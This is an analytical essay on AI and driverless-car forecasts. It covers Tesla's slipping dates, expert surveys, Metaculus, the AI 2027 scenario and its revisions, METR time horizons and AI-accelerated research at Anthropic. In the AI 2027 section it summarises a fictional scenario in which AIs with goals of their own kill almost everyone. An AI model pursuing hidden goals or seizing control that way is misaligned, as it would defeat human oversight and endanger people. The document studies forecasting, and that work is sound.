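In December 2015, Musk's date was December 2017, 24 months away. In October 2026, Tesla's date was the second quarter of 2027, about seven months away if measured to the middle of the quarter. Over those 10.8 years, the date slipped by 9.4 years.

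slip ratio = 9.4 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 0.87

In almost eleven years, the promised date came about 17 months closer. If the ratio stayed at 0.87, the remaining seven months would take a little more than four years, and owners would wait until early 2031. That projection deserves little weight because Tesla now runs cars with nobody inside, which it didn't do for most of the period.

The ratio also makes Tesla's record look better than it is, because the 2015 forecast had no geographical limit and the company has given no current date for a car that drives unsupervised everywhere. A fairer comparison starts in April 2025, when Musk expected owners to have unsupervised driving in many US cities by the end of that year. By October 2026, 1.5 years later, the date had slipped by 1.4 years, a ratio of about 0.9, even though the newer promise may cover fewer places.

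These ratios are unusual for a forecaster who controls the project. An outsider has to guess at the state of the work, but Musk could see Tesla's test results. He also had reasons to name an early date, because Tesla was selling the software in advance and investors valued the company partly on it. The dates reflect what Tesla wanted customers to expect more than what its engineers had measured. Huang (2026), in *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check*, noticed that Musk sounded more cautious last summer.

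Tesla's robotaxi service has progressed faster than Brooks predicted. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin that September. Tesla had 476 robotaxis registered in Texas by September 22, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*. By December the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 刘 (2026) in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. It is still tiny compared with Waymo's, and every car in the San Francisco Bay Area has a safety driver.

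### Waiting for approval in Europe

Tesla's dates for Europe also slipped, because it was still waiting for approval. The delay concerns the supervised version, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, so it has no bearing on when cars will drive unsupervised. On January 22, 2026, Musk expected approval in Europe and China in February. On December 3, 刘 reports, he hoped for both that month. The expected date moved back ten months in a little over ten months, a slip ratio of nearly 1.

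Twelve of the European Union's 27 members have already allowed Tesla's system nationally, according to Schock, but approval across the bloc needs a qualified majority of governments. France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused the system in July. On December 4 he announced that France would support it in a vote on December 15, according to Loupia (2026), in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*. France changed its position after months of safety concerns and road tests, according to Topalidou (2026), in *France to back EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted-driving system*. In China, Tesla switched the system on for some newer cars shortly after the shareholder meeting.

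This slip reflects less badly on Tesla's engineers than the others do, because a company can't set a regulator's timetable. Musk's date also had some official basis, since the Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, had confirmed a schedule in November 2025 with February 2026 as the target for a decision.

### Which car has arrived

Whether driverless cars are late, and by how much, depends on which car the forecaster meant.

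| Milestone | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public taxi rides with nobody at the wheel, in a limited area | Waymo, October 2020 |
| The same in at least ten US cities | Waymo, 2026 |
| A taxi service that never needs remote help | Not reached |
| Customers' existing cars driving unsupervised in limited areas | Tesla's target is the second quarter of 2027 |
| A private car that drives itself anywhere (level 5) | Not reached, and Tesla has no current date |
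| Most ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | Not reached |

Driverless cars arrived about three years later than Brin forecast, if a service in one city's suburbs is enough. The Lyft forecasts also required driverless cars to be common and cheap, and aren't close to coming true. Urmson's son would need a car that could take him anywhere he wanted to go, and Tesla's customers thought they were buying such a car in 2016.

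The Cybercab may be the next test. Tesla has invited some customers to buy one for personal use, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software, and Musk said on December 3 that the company would sell "a few" before the end of the month. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so it has to drive unsupervised. Its first private owners could therefore have an unsupervised car before the 2027 target for existing models. They will still need Tesla's help if the car gets stuck. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let an owner do so isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

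## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on human-level AI

Most of the people who predicted when driverless cars would arrive were building or selling them. Predictions about human-level AI also come from surveys, in which researchers ask many experts the same question and sometimes repeat it years later. Surveys include experts who would never announce a date publicly, so they are a better guide to ordinary expert opinion than a list of famous predictions.

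*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 and collects the results of earlier ones, including Donald Michie's from 1972. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of machine learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 that repeated the question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used an easier milestone. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

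| Year | Who was asked | Answers (response rate) | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 (unknown) | Computing with adult human intelligence | Between 1992 and 2022 |
| 2006 | Attendees of a conference on AI's 50th anniversary | 123 (unknown) | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| 2011 | Attendees of a conference on machine intelligence | 35 (41%) | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
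| 2012–13 | Attendees of two sets of conferences, Greek AI researchers, most-cited AI authors | 170 (31%) | A machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%), of which 296 usable | Machines that beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
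| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 |
| 2026 | Expert members of a standing panel | Not applicable | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The median date moved from 2040 in the 2012–13 poll to 2061 in the 2016 survey, but that wasn't a slip, because the respondents and the milestone were different. Of the 170 people in the earlier poll, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, which few researchers then studied unless they thought it was achievable. This group also had the highest response rate, 65%, compared with 10% for the Greek researchers. The 29 respondents from the list of most-cited authors had a median of 2050.

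In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about an easier milestone than the 2016 survey had used, one that left out up to a tenth of all tasks and required machines only to beat the median worker. Their respondents still gave a slightly later date, 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 answers when analyzed the same way. Researchers may have become more pessimistic in those three years, or they may not pay much attention to the exact definition.

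### One survey, two dates

The 2023 survey is the largest and gives the best evidence on how much question wording matters. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, preprint) sent invitations to 18,459 working email addresses. They kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on the future of AI would be no more likely than others to reply. After a trial showed that payment helped recruitment, they offered everyone $50.

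Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. That suggests enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample, but it also means most of these experts were giving fairly quick opinions on something they had not studied.

Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave the chance that it would come within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The survey's date is the year when the average reaches 50%. Both formats measure the same belief, but people who named years put HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

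A larger difference came from asking about jobs instead of tasks. While 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI, another 774 predicted when "full automation of labor" would be reached, meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human matters in itself.

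| Question | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (all occupations) | 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so the predicted date for every job should be no later than the date for every task. Instead, it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and they don't know why.

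They suggest several explanations for the 69-year gap between the HLMI and all-jobs dates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, though they would need a very bleak view of the century for that to explain the whole gap. Respondents may also have read the jobs question as being about adoption, despite the instructions. And before giving a date for all jobs, they had to give dates for four particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This last explanation seems the most plausible, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, while the HLMI question's "every task" is abstract.

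The HLMI date of 2047 is also inconsistent with another answer in the same survey. Respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, in 2050. Solving such problems is a task people do, so machines can't do every human task before they can do this one. A newspaper could accurately quote either 2047 or 2116 from this survey, but neither looks like a considered forecast.

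### Thirteen years closer in fourteen months

Changes between surveys should be more informative than the dates themselves, since the wording stayed the same.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the date for full automation 48 years closer.

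slip ratio for HLMI = (2047 − 2060) ÷ 1.17 ≈ −11

Such a short interval exaggerates the ratio. It was about −1.9 from 2016 to 2023, and nearly all of the movement came in the last fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The wider sample doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences answered much as the other respondents did.

The forecast date for the jobs question was less stable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier, so a good part of each move may have been noise. Respondents in the later surveys expected HLMI sooner than those in 2016 did, but they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare.

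These surveys compare different people, except for the one by Zhang and colleagues, who went back to the 2016 respondents and matched the answers of 49 of them. That group's HLMI date moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, a slip ratio of about 4. With so few people, the shift could easily be chance, but it is no sign that AGI was getting closer before 2022.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. The members include AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters," who have been unusually accurate in tournaments on geopolitical events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. Grace and colleagues had designed their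 2016 survey to take 12 minutes.

In the eighth round, held in April and May 2026, AGI meant an AI product on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor. This definition is demanding, but it leaves out the physical work that HLMI includes.

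The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

News reports quote 2050 as the experts' median, but that date assumes AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. Overall, they see an even chance of AGI by the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That level is halfway between the 50% mark at 2050 and the 75% mark at 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

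The question also asks when panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticized a related LEAP question, which asked what share of panelists would later say that progress had been rapid. The answer is a forecast of that vote, not the probability of rapid progress. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but said its main findings stood.

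Superforecasters used to be more doubtful. In a 2022 tournament, a group of about 30 gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The 2026 answers imply about 40% by 2047, though under different criteria.

The panel may still be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.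 These underestimates are some reason to expect forecasters' AGI dates to keep moving closer, although people who underestimate progress over the next year won't necessarily underestimate it through 2050.

### Metaculus

The stronger of the two general AI questions on Metaculus has a median of November 2030. It requires a machine to pass the two-hour Turing test, show robotic skills such as assembling a model car, and score highly on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Metaculus forecasters therefore expect a machine with some physical ability about twenty years before the LEAP experts expect one without any. The narrower criteria explain part of the gap, but the forecasters also differ, since anyone can join Metaculus.

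According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the predicted date for the weaker system was 2050 in early 2020. It then moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. January 2026 passed with the question still open. Since October 2025, the predicted date has moved only from August to September 2027.

The forecast date for the stronger system has moved both later and earlier. On Metaculus, it went from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 that October, a slip ratio of about 5. Copies of the page kept by Longterm Wiki show it then moving earlier, to April 2033 in February 2026 and September 2032 in March. It has since reached November 2030, a net slip of seven months. Comparing only two of these forecasts could suggest a rapid move in either direction.

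Some forecasters are more optimistic than the Metaculus crowd. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that half of the 421 respondents to a survey run from November 2024 to January 2025 expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common among people who work on AI safety. They chose to take part, so their forecast is weak evidence of what the field as a whole expects.

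### Kurzweil, Legg and Hassabis

A few people named a date long ago and kept it. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for 2029, which gives a slip ratio of 0 over 27 years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, settled on about 2028 more than a decade ago. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of thinking expected of a typical person, which is well short of HLMI.

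A ratio of 0 can also mean that the forecaster ignored the news, but in Kurzweil's case other people's forecasts have moved closer to his. In 2016 the researchers' median was 32 years later than his date, and by 2023 it was 18 years later. The stronger Metaculus date is now less than two years later than his. His date no longer looks eccentric, although this doesn't prove him right.

In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer," according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Taking the middle of each range, his predicted date moved about three and a half years earlier in 19 months, a slip ratio of roughly −2. He sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system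 only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Legg and Hassabis know more than most survey respondents about what is coming, but their company benefits if people believe AGI is near. It is hard to say how much to discount their dates for this conflict of interest.

### Dates that have passed and dates nobody can score

Of the medians in the first table, only the one from 1972 has passed. At least half of Michie's respondents expected adult human intelligence in a machine by 2022, and few people would say that any machine of that year had it. The January 2026 date on Metaculus has passed too. Some of the surveys' 10% dates have also passed, including 2022 in the 2012–13 poll and 2025 in the 2016 survey. Those aren't failed forecasts, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

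The survey date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the Metaculus date for a weaker form of AGI and Hassabis's date have all moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for an earlier AGI. But these methods are not fully independent, because the survey respondents and the Metaculus forecasters had all seen the same chatbots and could read one another's forecasts.

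Nobody can score most of these forecasts yet because their dates are still in the future, and waiting will only partly solve the problem. To judge a forecaster's probabilities, you check whether events given a 50% chance happen about half the time, which takes many forecasts. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so even a clear result in 2047 would provide just one data point for judging the 2,778 people who answered in 2023.

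Some forecasts will be hard to score even then. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its nine predictions in October 2026 with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich is more careful than most forecasters. He grades his predictions every year, and of the previous ten he marked two right, five partly right and three wrong. But without a definition, he will have to decide what AGI means after he knows what 2027 produced.

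## AI 2027 and its revisions

Unlike Benaich's undefined "AGI 2027", the best-known forecast about that year has several definitions. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that has published its milestones, its models and a record of how two of its members have changed their predicted dates since 2018.

### The scenario and its milestones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI helps the company make software progress 1.5 times as fast as its human researchers would alone. A year later, AI does nearly all the programming, and China steals the model. AI then takes over the rest of the research, with each generation helping to build the next one faster, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing China, and AIs with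 goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and its AIs turn out to be safe.

The authors didn't expect the details to come true. Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecasting models, said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he saw perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of AIs having the particular goals they have in the story. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario," meaning that about four futures in five would be slower.

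The group's forecasts now use four milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the group's definition of AGI |
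| Superintelligence | Much better than the best people at every cognitive task |

The original scenario had a "superhuman coder" instead of the Automated Coder, a slightly harder milestone, and placed it in March 2027.

### The time horizon

The forecast relied heavily on METR's measure of how long a task AI can do. METR times skilled people on programming tasks, or estimates how long they would take. It then tests an AI model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to task length. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person less than a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI takes.

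In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its revised estimate in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. *METR Time Horizons* describes even faster recent growth, about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024. The acceleration also appears outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

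The trend's implications for AGI are much less clear, because METR's tasks are mostly well specified and easy to check, while much real work is neither. A horizon measured on graphic design or forecasting could be very different. By the time of Lifland's interview, the best model had a horizon of about 14 hours, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test it.

### From a time horizon to a year

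The AI Futures Project published two versions of its model with the scenario. One extrapolated the time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps," estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for the differences between that test and real work, such as larger codebases and slower feedback. The group reported that the two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder.

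The extrapolated date depends a great deal on the shape of the curve. On an exponential curve every doubling takes equally long. On a "superexponential" one each doubling is quicker than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and every later one takes 90% as long as the one before it. Infinitely many doublings then take

6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite after five years. With a constant six-month doubling time, the same five years would turn a one-hour horizon into about 1,000 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work. Lifland gave a 45% weight to each of these shapes and 10% to slower growth.

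He had two reasons to expect a superexponential curve. An AI that beats people at every task has no task length at which it starts to fail, so its horizon must be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks also seems to require fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. These are reasonable arguments that the curve will bend upward eventually, but they give little indication of when. Lifland told AXRP that this uncertainty was one of the method's two main limitations. The other was that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI has to be to automate coding.

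### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing mainly that the superexponential curve had no empirical backing and an arbitrary formula. Several very different curves fitted the past data, so the fit couldn't justify choosing this one. The group had also set the RE-Bench date partly by judgment instead of using its own fitted curve, and a graph it had promoted on social media didn't show a typical run of the model.

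Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, apologized for the graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He agreed that the formula was fairly arbitrary and withdrew one of his arguments for it. But he defended using judgment where data didn't exist, and he thought the model was still the least bad one available. He said that even readers who ruled out a built-in superexponential trend should give more than a 10% chance to superhuman coders by the end of 2027 if they accepted the rest of the model.

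I think titotal was right about what kind of evidence the model provided.

The dates in AI 2027 were mostly the authors' judgment put into equations, and Lifland agreed that the model's many adjustable settings were a reason to distrust it. Forecasts based on judgment can still be good, and the authors revised theirs in response to criticism. A corrected version of the model gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder. In July 2025 Lifland delayed his predicted date for AGI by two years, partly because of the corrections and partly because a METR experiment had found that AI tools slowed some experienced programmers down.

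### Eight years of medians

The AI Futures Project has listed both men's median dates for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

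Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough, because Lifland inferred them from the chances Kokotajlo had given for 2040. The date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. If a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's slip ratios are:

2018 to January 2026: (2031 − 2070.5) ÷ 7.5 ≈ −5

December 2022 to January 2026: (2031 − 2027.5) ÷ 3.1 ≈ 1.1

Over the whole period, his predicted date moved almost 40 years closer. But his median forecast put AGI about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026. Both comparisons are accurate, so critics and supporters can each choose the starting year that suits their case.

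Between December 2022 and January 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast stayed at 2027 while Lifland's moved from 2050 to 2032, so the gap between them shrank from 23 years to five. After they published AI 2027 in April 2025, both forecasts moved later, by about three years per calendar year for Kokotajlo and five for Lifland. Over the whole period from July 2022 to January 2026, Lifland's forecast moved earlier by an average of about 4.4 years per calendar year.

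Newspapers noticed this change in January 2026. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and others ran similar stories. Some confused the modal year with a median and also mistook the new model's default result, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. The group's complaints about the coverage are fair, though it admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. But the newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, since his median had shifted by about two and a half years in nine months.

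### The dates move closer again

The group also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year passage from automated coding to superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The average combined very different measures, including benchmark scores, revenue and data centers. By the group's own estimates, the speedup AI gave to research, which drives the whole plot, was at only 17% of the prediction.

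By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that second change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

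In August the group adopted a method that avoids this guess. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A speedup of 1 means no help, so they assume that the extra part, the speedup minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's three settings were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra part has to grow from 1 to 19:

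5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The calculation is simple enough to try with other values that the group cites.

| Speedup now | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | About May 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The 1.04 is the low end of METR's range from an experiment with programmers. METR (2026) thinks the experiment understated the benefit, because more developers now refuse to take part if they have to do some of the work without AI. The 4 is the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate their gains. So the date varies by more than two and a half years depending on which estimate of today's speedup one believes.

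In the group's full model, the doublings get faster as AI takes over more of the coding. Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The group judged that events were running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It counted the mid-2026 chapter as more of a miss, since China hadn't merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted. It also specified that its dates assumed progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Its members hadn't applied that condition consistently before, so doing so may explain some of the change in their dates since January.

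### November 2026

The largest revision followed an investigation of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

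Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7 times, which would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. On November 10 all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

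In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. His median therefore moved at least a year earlier in under three months, which is a slip ratio of −4 or lower. He is the most bullish of the authors, so his AGI median has presumably returned to 2027, the year he named in December 2022. If so, his slip ratio over those four years is about 0.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, but its authors want companies and governments to do that. If they succeed, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

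Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress also comes from more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power to test ideas. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor would have to speed up four to nine times. Later discoveries are also harder, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

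### How much the public evidence supports

Few outsiders can check the finding that moved these dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration persuasive but concedes that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.)

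The new forecasts also differ by method.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least weight. If a model assigned a probability of under 4% to what happened, the few simulations that matched those events are its most extreme ones, and they may match for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

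In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) initially endorsed the METR findings and then had doubts. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli thinks extra compute for *experiments* probably contributed. He also notes that the findings concern only AI research. People who expect AGI late often think an automated researcher would still lack data about other kinds of work, and METR's measurements at Anthropic don't address that. This seems a stronger objection to the TED-AI forecast than to the one about researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

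### Anthropic's own dates

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made two forecasts that are now due or nearly due. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, judged in late 2025 that the 90% forecast hadn't come true, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

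Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code has probably come true at Anthropic since. Kwa (2026) cites the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If they still wrote as much code themselves as before, AI would account for seven-eighths of the total, or 88%. They presumably write less, which would make AI's share higher. The forecast would then have come true at Amodei's own company up to nine months late. That fits Todd's finding that AI company leaders' six-month forecasts tended to take six to 18 months to come true. Amodei didn't specify in the forecast whose code he meant, and Anthropic's figures don't show whether AI writes 90% of the code everywhere.

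The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to productivity. When Greenblatt wrote, AI probably already produced most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet the staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

In March 2025, Anthropic officially told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt made this testable by taking it to mean that such AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, most remote scientific research and the vast majority of remote office work. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as false. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

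Greenblatt based his 6% estimate partly on the METR trend, which implied an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. A model passed that in May. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. His 6% now looks too low, but most of the methods in the November update still put even the Superhuman AI Researcher after his July deadline.

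## Milestones that arrived earlier than forecast

AI has progressed faster than some forecasts predicted, including Greenblatt's 6%, though these cases are less well known. The oldest clear case is the board game Go.

### Go

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess, so the number of possible sequences grows much faster. Programmers also struggled to write rules for scoring an unfinished game, because a stone may start to matter only a hundred moves later. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go.

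By 2014, computers looked much closer to beating professionals at Go. The program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional who gave it a head start of four stones. Its programmer, Rémi Coulom, told *Wired* that winning without a head start might take ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. Nick Bostrom estimated a similar date that year, noting that programs were gaining about one rank a year.

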